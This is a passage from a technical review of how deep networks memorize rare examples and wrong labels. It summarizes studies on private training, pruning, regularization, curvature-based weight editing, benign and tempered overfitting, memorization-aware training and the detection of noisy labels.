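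Zhang, Xie and colleagues compared ordinary and private training on artificial data. Ordinary training learned the shared feature and the varying patterns to a similar degree, while private training still learned the shared feature but much less of the varying patterns. They then trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, both without privacy and with privacy at $\varepsilon=8$, and ranked the test images by how much each one added to the variation within its class. Accuracy on the most and least unusual images was nearly the same without privacy, but with privacy it was much lower on the most unusual ones.

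These results support the idea that private training suppresses the learning of unusual detail. They are weaker evidence for Feldman's argument about frequency, because an image can look unusual without belonging to a rare subpopulation. The datasets also had no added wrong labels, so the experiments measured what private training loses but not how many wrong labels it might have kept the network from learning.

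### What compression changes

Compression can limit memorization because a network usually needs extra capacity to fit a label that the rest of the data does not predict. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, studied pruning, which sets a network's smallest weights to zero during training. They trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at each pruning level. Removing half the weights reduced average test accuracy only from 76.68% to 75.87%, and removing 90% reduced it to 72.60%.

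The average loss in accuracy was small, but the effect differed widely between classes. With half of the weights removed, 170 of the 1,000 classes gained or lost significantly more accuracy than the average. With 90% removed, 637 did. The test would flag about 50 classes by chance, so the 68 it flagged with 30% of the weights removed are weak evidence of an effect, but the larger counts are strong evidence. The losses were also more concentrated than the gains. Storing weights at lower precision caused less disruption, and the test flagged 119 classes for the most aggressive version.

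Hooker and colleagues then looked for test images on which the most common prediction changed after pruning. At 90% pruning, these made up about 10% of the test set. They asked 85 people to examine a sample of affected and unaffected images without telling them which were which.

| What people found | Affected images | Unaffected images |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong, or image too unclear to support it | 20% | 9% |
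| Several objects in the image | 59% | 40% |
| Very similar classes to tell apart | 44% | 9% |

Pruning therefore changed predictions both on images with doubtful labels and on images that required fine but legitimate distinctions, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab. We would expect this from a method that cannot distinguish wrong labels from rare knowledge. The evidence is indirect, though, because these were test images, whose labels the networks had never trained on. Unpruned networks also classified only about 40% of the affected images correctly, so pruning mostly changed predictions that were already unreliable.

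### Can regularization block wrong labels at little cost?

An experiment that predates Feldman's paper seems to support the opposite conclusion. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with its real labels and, separately, with random ones. They repeated this at many strengths of several regularizers, including weight decay, dropout (which switches off random units during training), and noise added to the images or to the network's internal activity.

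Arpit and colleagues found that some regularizers could greatly reduce a network's accuracy on random training labels without reducing its accuracy on new images when it trained on real labels. Dropout worked best, especially when combined with training on images altered to fool the network. They concluded that networks do not learn real data by brute-force memorization, and that regularization can hinder memorization without hindering useful learning.

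Feldman replied that the regularized networks were still memorizing real labels. Nearly all of them reached almost perfect training accuracy, but their test accuracy was at most 78%. The gap between training and test accuracy estimates the average memorization score, so a gap of about 22 points implies an average score of about 0.22. To fit 50,000 random labels, a network must memorize nearly all of them, but it can fit the real labels by memorizing far fewer. A regularizer can prevent a network from memorizing the random labels and still let it memorize enough real ones to fit them, so the experiment does not show that useful memorization is unnecessary.

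Feldman also noted that only two of the regularizers kept networks from fitting the real training labels almost perfectly, and even these allowed about 97% training accuracy. They were also the only two for which a weaker ability to fit random labels clearly coincided with lower test accuracy. This fits the theory, but the pattern is based on two cases and was found after the fact. Both regularizers also hide parts of the input images or add noise to them, which could lower accuracy without affecting memorization.

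The first part of the reply shows that we can't conclude that memorization does not help. But regularization might still stop a network from fitting a few wrong labels in an otherwise correct dataset without doing much harm. Arpit and colleagues' regularization test could not settle this because it used real and random labels in separate training runs.

### Training a network not to recognise its own images

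Becker and colleagues tested this possibility by extending their random-label experiment. This time they trained the rest of the network to make the extra output layer, or head, fail at predicting each image's random label:

1. The head learns to predict the random labels from the network's features. This training changes only the head.
2. If the head gives an image's random label probability $\hat p$, the features receive a penalty proportional to $-\log(1-\hat p)$, which grows rapidly as $\hat p$ approaches 1. (The paper prints this without the minus sign, which would reward the features for identifying images.)
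3. The penalty changes only the layers that produce the features, while the ordinary classifier continues to learn the real labels.

The head is trained to find details that identify each image, while the penalty trains the features to discard them. On ImageNet, a vision transformer trained this way reached 68.5% test accuracy, 1.5 points more than without the penalty, while its training accuracy fell. Using ten heads with different random labels raised test accuracy to 69.2%. The improvement disappeared when Becker and colleagues reshuffled the random labels on every pass through the data, so that the head had nothing to learn, which is good evidence that the gain came from suppressing information about individual images.

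On CIFAR-100, even a weak version of the same penalty reduced test accuracy. This happened with both a convolutional network and a vision transformer, so architecture does not explain the difference from ImageNet. Suppressing memorization also did not improve accuracy on Yahoo! Answers, a text dataset.

They then replaced 10% of ImageNet's training labels with random ones. With the penalty, the network fit fewer of the wrong labels, training accuracy on the correct labels stayed high, and test accuracy rose substantially. Dropout, weight decay and label smoothing, which trains a network to be less confident, gave similar improvements. Weight decay could reduce the fit to wrong labels almost to zero. This partly supports Arpit and colleagues, since ordinary regularizers reduced the fit to wrong labels and improved accuracy even when correct and wrong labels were mixed. But random errors fall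 mostly on images that resemble many correctly labelled ones, so they are easier to reject than errors on singletons. An overall improvement can also hide losses on rare images.

### Why the effect depends on the data

Becker and colleagues explain the opposite results on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 by how thoroughly each dataset samples its classes. Suppose the training set contains thousands of owls in many settings. A network that cannot use the details of individual photographs has to rely on what they share, which will mostly be the features of owls. If the set contains only four owls, all photographed at dusk, the shared feature might be dim light. Memorizing the four owls would then work better, since a new owl may look like one of them even in a photograph taken at noon.

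They tested this by training the same network on smaller and smaller parts of ImageNet. The penalty improved test accuracy only when the network was trained on a large part of the dataset, even though networks trained on less data memorized more. If memorization were always harmful, suppressing it should have helped most on the smallest datasets. The earlier result on ImageNet-LT, where the penalized network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images, agrees with this explanation.

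The number of images per class does not fully explain the effect of suppression, however, since suppression reduced accuracy even on CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images in each class. Classes can also differ in how varied their images are, and Becker and colleagues did not separately measure how well either dataset covers that variety. Until someone does, we cannot use the hypothesis to predict whether suppression will help on a new dataset.

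The CIFAR-100 result shows a loss that Feldman's theorem leaves out. The theorem calculates the added error from training labels that a network fails to fit, but on CIFAR-100 the penalty lowered test accuracy without reducing training accuracy. This widened the generalization gap, so the average memorization score must have risen. The network still memorized labels, but apparently with features that carried over less well to new images. In the theorem's terms, this would be weaker coupling between training examples and the rest of their subpopulations. A method can therefore make a network lose useful knowledge even if the network still fits every training label.

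On ImageNet, training accuracy fell and test accuracy rose, so the average memorization score fell. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares an algorithm with the best possible one. An ordinary network falls short of that standard, so a change that leaves some singletons unfitted can still help if it improves predictions elsewhere.

The penalty also moved some memorization instead of removing it. When Becker and colleagues applied it only to the last of the transformer's 12 layers, random labels became harder to predict from the final three layers but easier to predict from layers 2 to 6. The real classes also became easier to predict from the earlier layers. Becker and colleagues suggest that the network was turning details of individual images into class information sooner, before the penalized layer could expose them.

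Penalizing every layer prevented this shift, but test accuracy no longer improved, and heads placed inside the last four transformer blocks could still recover some random labels. Penalizing only layer 8 raised test accuracy about as much as penalizing the last layer, although random labels became easy to predict again a few layers later. The gain on ImageNet therefore does not require removing identifying information from the network's final features. In a separate test, an attacker used the network's outputs to guess whether an image had been in the training set. Penalizing the last layer reduced the attacker's success rate only from 64.3% to 62.3% (chance is 50%).

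### Removing weights that few examples use

Memorization can also be suppressed after training. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* by editing a trained network's weights according to curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a particular direction. A memorized example often has high curvature in a few directions, because small changes to the weights can make the network forget it. These directions differ between memorized examples, so their high curvature mostly averages out over many examples. Directions that support a widely used skill keep a high average curvature, because many examples depend on them. Removing the directions with low average curvature should therefore remove memorized material first.

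The edit takes four steps:

1. Run a sample of data through the trained network, using about 20 million tokens of text for a language model or 10,000 images for a vision model. For a chosen weight matrix $W$, record the activations $a$ that enter it and the gradients $g$ of the loss at its output.
2. Compute the averages $A=\mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}]$ and $G=\mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}]$. Find the eigenvectors $v_j$ of $A$ and $u_i$ of $G$, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$ and $\nu_i$.
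3. Rewrite the matrix as a sum of simple components, $W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^{\top}$, where $C_{ij}=u_i^{\top}Wv_j$. The estimated curvature of each component is $\nu_i\mu_j$.
4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the others to zero. The share was 75% for the vision model and 60% for the language model.

The calculation doesn't need correct labels because it uses labels drawn from the model's own predictions. However, Merullo and colleagues used known memorized examples to choose which layers to edit.

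They first tested the edit on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with 10% of the labels replaced by random ones.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labelled training images given their false label | 81.6% | 3.5% |
| Wrongly labelled training images given their true label | 10.5% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy on new images | 67.0% | 71.7% |

The edited network labelled most of these images correctly, at a rate not far below its accuracy on new images, but it fell short of the 77.2% reached by a network trained without the added errors. Since the errors were random, most of them fell on images whose true label the network could infer from similar ones. Merullo and colleagues did not separately report the edited network's accuracy on rare images with correct labels, so we can't tell whether it also lost some of those labels.

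### Facts, arithmetic and recitation

The language-model results show more clearly what else such an edit removes. Merullo and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, a language model with public training data. To measure recitation, they gave it the first 64 tokens of a memorized passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 48 exactly. They also tested it on the last eight tokens of well-known historical quotations, which they had not used to tune the edit.

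| Test | Score before | Score after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3% |
| Historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 16% |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66% |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74% |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83% |
| Trivia with the relevant Wikipedia page supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95% |
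| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106% |

The most informative comparison is between the two versions of the trivia test. The model lost much less performance when it could read the answer than when it had to recall it, so the edit mainly damaged stored facts rather than the ability to answer questions. Across the tests, the model kept 95 to 106% of its performance on logical reasoning, 93 to 99% on questions with a source supplied, 74 to 86% on facts from memory, and 66 to 74% on mathematics. It also became worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity, which rose from 19.04 to 22.84 (higher is worse).

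Suppressing memorization reduced accuracy most on the rarest facts. Merullo and colleagues compared 26 kinds of factual relation, such as the largest city in a country or the chief executive of a company. Accuracy on the most common kinds changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on company chief executives fell by 78% of its original value. The ranking is approximate because they used an indirect measure of frequency, taken from an earlier model with different training data. The pattern still matches what long-tail theory predicts. But these facts may not be singletons, and nobody measured how much each one depended on a single document.

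The loss of arithmetic is harder to interpret. In one problem about flocks of sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized many sums, or that exact calculation may depend on specialized weights that the model does not use for most text. If the second explanation is right, low average curvature identifies rarely used abilities as well as memorized data, and an edit that removes the memorized data will also damage those abilities.

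Merullo and colleagues also tried BalancedSubnet, which learns which weights to remove by using examples of the passages it should suppress. It preserved more knowledge, with scores of 76.6 on trivia questions answered from memory and 61.0 on school mathematics. But the model still recited 60% of the historical quotations, which were not among those examples.

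## Does fitting wrong labels damage the rest of what a model learns?

Methods that suppress memorization tend to remove rare knowledge along with the errors. The alternative is to let a model fit every label, including the wrong ones. In Feldman's model this does little harm, because a wrong label spoils predictions only on its own subpopulation. A real network uses the same weights for many kinds of example, so a wrong label could also harm predictions on other subpopulations. The less damage wrong labels do, the less important it is to be able to find them.

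### How noise can disappear among unimportant directions

Linear regression predicts a number from a weighted sum of input variables. With more variables than training examples, many sets of weights fit the training targets exactly, including their noise. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) studied the exact fit whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. They asked when it predicts new data almost as well as the best possible weights, an outcome they call benign overfitting.

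Suppose a linear regression has one input variable with variance 1, which determines the true value, and 100,000 irrelevant variables with variance 0.0001 each. There are 1,000 training examples, and each target is the true value plus random noise. Each example's values for the irrelevant variables form a vector, and with 100,000 variables, any two of these vectors are nearly perpendicular. The regression can therefore match one noisy target by adding a multiple of that example's vector to the weights, which hardly changes its predictions on the other 999 examples.

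A new example overlaps with each stored fingerprint by only about $1/\sqrt{100{,}000}$, or 0.3%. The 1,000 stored errors have random signs and mostly cancel. So although the regression fits all the noise, this adds only about 1,000/100,000, or 1%, of the noise variance to the error on new data.

The irrelevant variables must also have a small total variance, or the regression will use them to fit the true values as well. Here the total is 10, so the relevant variable keeps about 1,000/1,010, or 99%, of its correct weight. If each irrelevant variable had variance 0.01 instead, the total would be 1,000, and the relevant variable would keep half of its correct weight.

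Bartlett and colleagues proved a general version. Sort the directions in the input space by variance, $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$, and let $k^*$ be the number of large directions, after which the remaining variances are small but numerous. Up to constant factors, the noise adds

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right),\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2},$$

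to the expected error, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. $R_k$ is an effective count of the small directions, and equals their actual number when they all have the same variance. In the example, $k^*=1$ and $R_{k^*}=100{,}000$, so the two terms are 0.001 and 0.01. The bound holds from below as well as from above, so an exact fit is harmless only if the unimportant directions far outnumber the examples.

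That condition is easy to meet when the number of dimensions grows faster than the dataset, but very hard to meet when the distribution is fixed and infinite-dimensional, because the variances must shrink almost exactly as $1/k$. The fitting method also matters. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that for other ways of choosing among exact fits, such as minimizing the sum of the weights' absolute values, the answer can differ between Gaussian and non-Gaussian data.

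The mechanism also suggests why benign overfitting offers little assurance that wrong labels on rare examples are harmless. A fitted error does no harm in the regression because no new example shares the fingerprint that holds it. But the collection's only colugo has features that the next colugo will share, such as its gliding membrane. If the network attaches the wrong label "bird" to those features, the error will carry over to the next colugo. Memorizing a correct label for a rare example is useful because it carries over in the same way. A correct label stored only in a fingerprint would not help the network classify new examples.

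### Networks usually pay part of the price

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, argued that overfitting harms most networks trained to fit every label but does not ruin them. They classify a learning method by its error as the training set grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the best achievable, catastrophic if it approaches that of random guessing, and tempered if it falls anywhere in between.

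The nearest-neighbour rule is a simple example of tempered overfitting. With two classes and 10% of labels flipped at random, the nearest training example has a wrong label 10% of the time. The rule therefore gets about 10% of new examples wrong, no matter how much training data it has.

Mallinar and colleagues found similar behaviour in trained networks. They reduced CIFAR-10 to two classes, animals and vehicles, flipped varying shares of the training labels, and trained a wide residual network until it fitted all of them. More flipped labels meant more errors on correctly labelled test images, and the error rate levelled off above zero as they added training data. In their classification experiments, it tended to rise by about one percentage point for each point of label noise. The vision transformer that Merullo and colleagues later used for their curvature edit fits this pattern, since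 randomizing 10% of its ImageNet labels lowered its accuracy by about ten points.

At that rate, random errors in 5% of labels would lower accuracy by about five points. In Feldman's ten-class Zipf example, leaving every singleton unfitted lowers it by about seven points. These losses are close enough that neither fitting everything nor leaving singletons unfitted is obviously the better choice.

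The disagreement with Bartlett and colleagues arises mostly because the studies hold different quantities fixed. Benign overfitting needs the number of dimensions to stay well above the number of examples, but a real task's number of dimensions stays fixed as people collect more data. Mallinar and colleagues calculated the effect for kernel regression, which predicts from a new point's similarity to the training points. If the variances in the kernel's directions shrink as $k^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha>1$, an exact fit ends up with an error of $\alpha$ times the noise variance, which exceeds the best possible error by $\alpha-1$ times the noise variance. For the common Laplace kernel, $\alpha=(d+1)/d$ in $d$ dimensions, so the excess is 10% of the noise variance at $d=10$ and 1% at $d=100$. The derivation relies on approximations from statistical physics, but experiments matched it closely.

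Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that input dimension has a similar effect in two-layer networks. In their task, the correct label is always +1, and a share $p$ of the training labels are flipped to −1. With one input dimension, some flipped points sit next to each other. Wherever five in a row are flipped, the network must output −1 somewhere between them, so it makes mistakes on new points there. They proved that the error is between about $p^5$ and $\sqrt p$, ignoring constants, and that it is proportional to $p$ under a stronger assumption about where training ends.

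In high dimensions, random points are far apart and nearly perpendicular, so the network can fit each flipped label with little effect on its predictions for new points. The error then shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. However, the same networks can overfit catastrophically without bias terms (constants added inside each neuron). *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves tempered overfitting for deep networks with binary weights, both for the smallest network that fits the noisy labels and for a typical one among all that do.

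Most of this damage comes late in training. When Mallinar and colleagues trained networks to tell photographed 0s from 1s, the networks they stopped at the best moment approached zero test error as the data grew, despite the noise, while those that went on to fit every label did not. But average accuracy on two well-represented digits can't show whether early stopping also leaves rare correct labels unlearned. The experiments also used moderately sized datasets and random errors, and the slope of about one remains unexplained.

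### False answers built on correct calculations

When a task's labels follow a strict rule, a network can fit false answers and lose almost no accuracy on new examples. In *Reason to Rote*, for example, models learned from 40,000 additions, and in the main experiments 5% of these had false answers that differed from the true sum in every digit. The models learned the correct sums before the false ones. After fitting the false ones too, a small four-layer transformer still got nearly all new sums right.

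A second task required two steps of reasoning. The training text described invented people and their relationships, and the questions had the form "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer, a model had to identify Adam's mentor, Drew, and then recall that Drew has a crush on Helen. The researchers replaced some training answers with random names.

They then looked for the correct answers inside models that had memorized the false ones. For addition, they applied the model's output layer to its intermediate layers, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. One layer before the end, this gave the correct first digit on about half of the corrupted sums and the false digit on about a tenth. At the last layer, the false digit appeared almost every time. In the two-step task, a simple classifier trained on a middle layer recovered the correct person more than 30% of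 the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The models still computed steps towards the right answer before late layers replaced it with the false one.

A correct answer in the intermediate layers could be a leftover that the model no longer uses. To test this, the researchers erased the intermediate person, Drew in the example, from the model's internal state. If the model only looked up the memorized answer, it would not need Drew, but the erasure made it substantially less likely to give that answer. The erasure hurt correct answers on new questions even more.

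Other interventions suggest that the false answers are not stored in a single place. Disabling the attention heads that read the numbers' first digits badly damaged correct addition but did less damage to memorized answers. Disabling the heads that read the second digits did about as much damage to memorized answers but only slightly damaged correct addition. In later layers, memorization showed up as small exceptions in neurons that otherwise behaved as before. One neuron normally responded strongly to sums in the 7,000s, but its activation fell from 2.07 to 0.18 for 3536 + 4028, which the training data gave as 6108 instead of 7564. Restoring neuron activations from before memorization largely removed the false answers, and accuracy on new sums was 100%.

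These results look close to benign overfitting, unlike the tempered overfitting that Mallinar and colleagues saw on images. A likely reason is that a single rule determines all the correct answers, so there are no rare cases to learn separately, and 95% of the training labels confirm that rule. The experiments show that a network can isolate errors that contradict a well-supported rule, but not what happens when an error falls on an example that no rule covers. Capacity also matters. On the two-step task with 10% noise, a four-layer model reached only 68% accuracy on new questions, which is why the main experiments used eight layers. A larger model, with half a billion parameters, showed the same late override on addition, but it was trained from scratch on that task alone.

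### A rule that survives under 80% noise

In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) used much noisier labels. They trained two-layer networks with up to about 4,000 hidden neurons to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The training set contained half of the 12,769 possible pairs. Once networks were large enough to fit every training label, including any wrong ones, increasing their size further generally improved test accuracy.

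At very high noise levels, the networks' answers on new pairs were poor. Liu and Lu asked whether the networks had failed to learn the rule or had learned it and buried it. A known exact solution to the noise-free task gave them something to look for. In that solution, which uses neurons that square their input, each neuron's weights form waves over the 113 numbers:

$$u_a=\lambda\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{2\pi\omega a}{113}+\varphi_a\Big),\quad v_b=\lambda\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{2\pi\omega b}{113}+\varphi_b\Big),\quad w_c=\lambda\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{2\pi\omega c}{113}+\varphi_c\Big),$$

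with $\varphi_a+\varphi_b=\varphi_c$. Here $u$ and $v$ are the weights from the two input numbers, $w$ the weights to the possible answers, and $\omega$ the neuron's frequency. Squaring the sum of the two input waves produces, among other terms, a wave in $a+b$. It lines up with the output wave when $c$ is the correct remainder, and summing over neurons with many frequencies makes that answer stand out.

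Liu and Lu used this structure to filter their trained networks, whose neurons were of the more usual ReLU type:

1. For each neuron, find the strongest frequency in its output weights.
2. Keep only that frequency in its input and output weights, and remove the rest.
3. Run the network with the filtered weights.

With 80% of the training labels wrong, the filtered network reached nearly perfect test accuracy. The parts that the filter removed had mostly fit the wrong labels. The correct rule was recoverable because the errors were random. It still agrees with 20% of the labels, while another rule, such as "the correct answer plus one", agrees with fewer than 1%.

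The damage was milder in a transformer trained on a noisy version of the same task. It fitted all its training labels but got only 76.8% of new pairs right. Keeping just the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer raised this to 87.8% and cut the share of false labels it reproduced from 100% to 36.8%. Accuracy on correctly labelled training pairs fell only to 98.1%.

Fitting the noise damaged the network's answers, but someone who knew what form the rule would take could reverse much of the damage. Nobody has a comparable formula for recognizing a nightjar in a photograph, though. Liu and Lu also tried a method that doesn't require knowing the rule's form, removing the neurons that could affect the output least. This improved accuracy far less than the frequency filter did, because the rule and the memorized errors shared neurons too thoroughly for pruning to separate them. The learned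 rule also suffered somewhat, since at higher noise fewer neurons had a clear frequency and the waves matched the exact solution less closely.

Liu and Lu also found that networks fitted wrong labels slightly sooner than correct ones at the start of training, the reverse of the order in *Reason to Rote*. They attribute this to training on the whole dataset at every step, which they say gives each example in the smaller, wrongly labelled group a stronger push from the combined update. Small batches should weaken the effect, because a push that helps fit one batch's wrong labels rarely helps with the next batch's. The task may also contribute. These networks fitted their whole training set long before they learned the rule, so correct labels had no early advantage.

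Their evidence that the effect extends to images is much weaker. After the first pass over MNIST with 5% noise, a network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones. But a network that gives the correct digit 2.86% of the time gives one of the nine others 97.14% of the time. If the wrong labels are spread evenly across those nine, it will match about 10.8% of them without memorizing any. The same calculation closely reproduces the result at 20% noise. By the second pass, the network matched 46% of the correct labels and 6% of the wrong ones.

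Memorizing by rote need not prevent later learning either, according to Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*. They had a language model memorize 100 invented facts about authors, with a meaningless symbol in place of the relation. Then they trained it for one pass on 50 of those facts, phrased as an ordinary prompt. After this second stage, the model answered 35% of differently worded prompts correctly if it had done three passes of rote learning, and 98% if it had done 20. The facts were not wrong labels, since nothing contradicted them. But if a model memorized a false fact about an obscure author, later training could presumably lead it to repeat that fact in answer to many more questions.

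### When memorized exceptions protect a bad rule

In the arithmetic experiments, the networks memorized exceptions to a correct rule. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that learn a misleading rule and memorize the correct labels that contradict it. In its example, most cows are photographed on grass and most camels on sand, so the background is a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

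Suppose the background matches the animal in 90% of the training photographs, and the network picks up background more quickly than shape. Training then goes as follows:

1. The network learns to label grass "cow" and sand "camel", which fits 90% of the photographs.
2. The remaining errors are cows on sand and camels on grass.
3. If the photographs have no individual details to memorize, the network can reduce these errors only by using the animal's shape. It does so, and then classifies new photographs correctly whatever the background.
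4. If the photographs do have such details, the network can use them to memorize the exceptions one at a time. The training error reaches zero, and little pressure remains to learn the shape.

Theorem 2.2 in the paper proves both outcomes for a linear classifier with very weak regularization, as the number of examples grows. The classifier fits the whole training set in either case, but its predictions on new examples approach the true label when examples have no individual details and the background's label when they do. The second result requires enough dimensions of detail to keep the examples nearly perpendicular, and a spurious feature strong enough to be learned first. These dimensions of detail are similar to the fingerprints in benign overfitting.

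A classifier that follows the background is right about 90% of the time on new photographs from the same source. If cows and camels later appear equally often on both backgrounds, it is right only half the time, and it misclassifies every cow on sand.

Feldman's theorem does not cover that loss, because it assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. The shift raises the share of exceptions from 10% to 50%, so failing to learn them properly causes five times as much error. The theorem also gives no reason to memorize these exceptions, since the animal's shape is enough to predict their labels. A network that learned the shape would label the cow on sand correctly without training on that photograph.

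### Putting more pressure on the exceptions

Bayat and colleagues proposed a remedy, memorization-aware training (MAT). It starts by training two networks on random halves of the data, so that every example gets a prediction from a network that did not train on it. These held-out predictions tend to follow the spurious feature. MAT calibrates them against the recorded labels and trains a new network $f$ with the loss

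$$\ell\Big(\mathrm{softmax}\big(f(x)+\log \bar p(x)\big),\,y\Big),$$

where $\bar p(x)$ holds the calibrated probabilities. The added term already supplies the background's vote during training, so the new network gains little by learning it again. On a cow on sand, the term favours "camel", and the network must find strong evidence for "cow" to overcome it. In a small simulation, simply giving such examples more weight changed the path of training but not the classifier it eventually reached. Shifting the outputs changed the final classifier as well.

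Tests of MAT used photographs of water and land birds with swapped backgrounds (Waterbirds), photographs of celebrities classified by hair colour (CelebA), sentence pairs (MultiNLI) and online comments (CivilComments). Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the group it handles worst, such as waterbirds on land. The figures below come from runs that used group labels to choose the final model but not to train it.

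| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, MAT | Average, ordinary training | Average, MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 88.1% | 97.3% | 90.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 90.5% | 95.6% | 92.4% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 74.6% | 82.4% | 79.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.5% | 74.0% | 83.1% | 84.3% |

The gains for the worst groups were large on the two image datasets, though two other methods did slightly better on Waterbirds. Average accuracy fell on three of the four datasets, probably because the spurious feature still predicts the correct label for most test examples. So whether MAT is an improvement depends on which examples the classifier will be used on.

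Bayat and colleagues also estimated memorization on Waterbirds. Ordinary training gave the minority groups higher scores than the majority groups, while MAT lowered the scores and made them more even. This is weak evidence that less memorization caused the gains, because anything that helps a network label minority birds it hasn't seen will lower those birds' scores. The controlled example is more convincing because the researchers could remove the individual details and watch the network learn the right feature.

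### Would the remedy also amplify wrong labels?

Bayat and colleagues studied noisy targets, but only with ordinary training. In a regression experiment, they varied the strength of the individual details that a model could use for memorization. When these details were weak, the model learned the true function and stored the noise in sharp spikes at the training points, so nearby predictions stayed accurate. When the details were ten times stronger, the model relied on them and learned the function only partly. When there were none, it bent the function itself to pass through the noisy targets and predicted new points badly. They call these outcomes good, bad and ugly memorization. They liken the good kind to the useful memorization Feldman describes, but the spikes in their experiment are only harmless.

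Storing exceptions separately can thus help or hurt. It protects the true function when the exceptions are random errors, but it protects a misleading rule when they are correct labels that contradict that rule. The two cases look the same from the training loss alone.

MAT doesn't separate rare examples from mislabelled ones either. Suppose the calibrated held-out probability of the recorded label is 3% for both a cow on sand labelled "cow" and a clear tabby labelled "dog". If the new network assigns equal probability to the two possible labels, ordinary training gives either example a loss of 0.69. MAT gives both a loss of 3.5 and pushes the network about twice as hard towards the recorded label. This helps with the cow but makes matters worse for the tabby. Calibration can't separate them, because it makes the same correction for any two examples with the same held-out predictions.

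The paper does not test MAT on data with added wrong labels, but a simple calculation suggests that even a low rate of them could be a problem. Suppose again that the background matches the animal in 90% of photographs, that the held-out predictions follow the background, and that annotators flip 5% of the labels at random. The badly predicted examples are then the correctly labelled exceptions (9.5% of the dataset) and the mislabelled ordinary photographs (4.5%). About a third of the examples that MAT emphasizes would therefore have wrong labels, compared with 5% of the whole dataset.

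At 10% label noise, half of the emphasized examples have wrong labels, so the animal's shape doesn't predict the recorded label within that group. Shape is still the better predictor across the full dataset, where it agrees with 90% of the recorded labels and the background agrees with only 82%. An experiment with both kinds of exception in the same training set could test whether MAT can still learn the shape from that difference while pushing the network hard towards the false labels.

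## Can training behaviour tell a wrong label from a rare correct one?

MAT treats a correctly labelled cow on sand and a tabby labelled "dog" the same way, because it relies only on what a network predicts for examples it hasn't trained on. During training, we can also record when the network learns each label, how it responds to altered copies of the image, and whether later training changes its answer. Several of these signals are good at finding errors like the tabby's label, but almost none of the tests include wrong labels on rare examples, where the long-tail argument implies that errors should be hardest to identify.

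### Why the usual signals mix them up

The most common way to look for wrong labels is to flag examples with a high loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the recorded label. Suppose a network gives the nightjar's label "bird" a probability of 6% and the tabby's label "dog" 3%, as in the table of four photographs. The losses are 2.8 and 3.5, while an ordinary tabby labelled "cat" has a loss of about 0.01. A cut-off between 2.8 and 3.5 would separate these two photographs, but another correctly labelled nightjar could easily have a loss above the cut-off and be flagged.

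When a dataset has a few large classes and many small ones, wrong labels can be hard to tell from correct labels in the small classes. *Robust Long-Tailed Learning under Label Noise* (2021) explains that networks often misclassify correctly labelled examples from small classes, so a rule that trusts only examples with low loss treats them as errors. *Combating Noisy Labels in Long-Tailed Image Classification* (2022) shows that the losses of these examples overlap heavily with those of mislabelled ones. *Label-Noise Learning with Intrinsically Long-Tailed Data* (2022) finds that existing selection methods often fail to pick out the correct examples in small classes.

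Learning time has the same weakness. Networks usually learn widely shared patterns first and fit the exceptions later, and both the nightjar and the tabby mislabelled "dog" are exceptions. Kozal and colleagues use the training step after which a network always labels an example correctly as a substitute for the memorization score, because it takes less compute. They note that earlier work used the same idea to detect noisy labels, so the same measurement serves as a sign of both memorization and error. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) describes a similar substitute, the example's average loss over all of training. The memorization score itself can't separate the two examples either, since it was 0.91 for the nightjar and 0.95 for the tabby.

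Published accuracy figures can hide a detector's inability to tell wrong labels from rare correct ones. Researchers usually report the AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose that 17% of correctly labelled examples are singletons, as in the Zipf example, and that a detector separates wrong labels perfectly from the other 83% but does no better than guessing when it compares them with singletons. Its AUC is still 0.83 × 1 + 0.17 × 0.5, or about 0.915.

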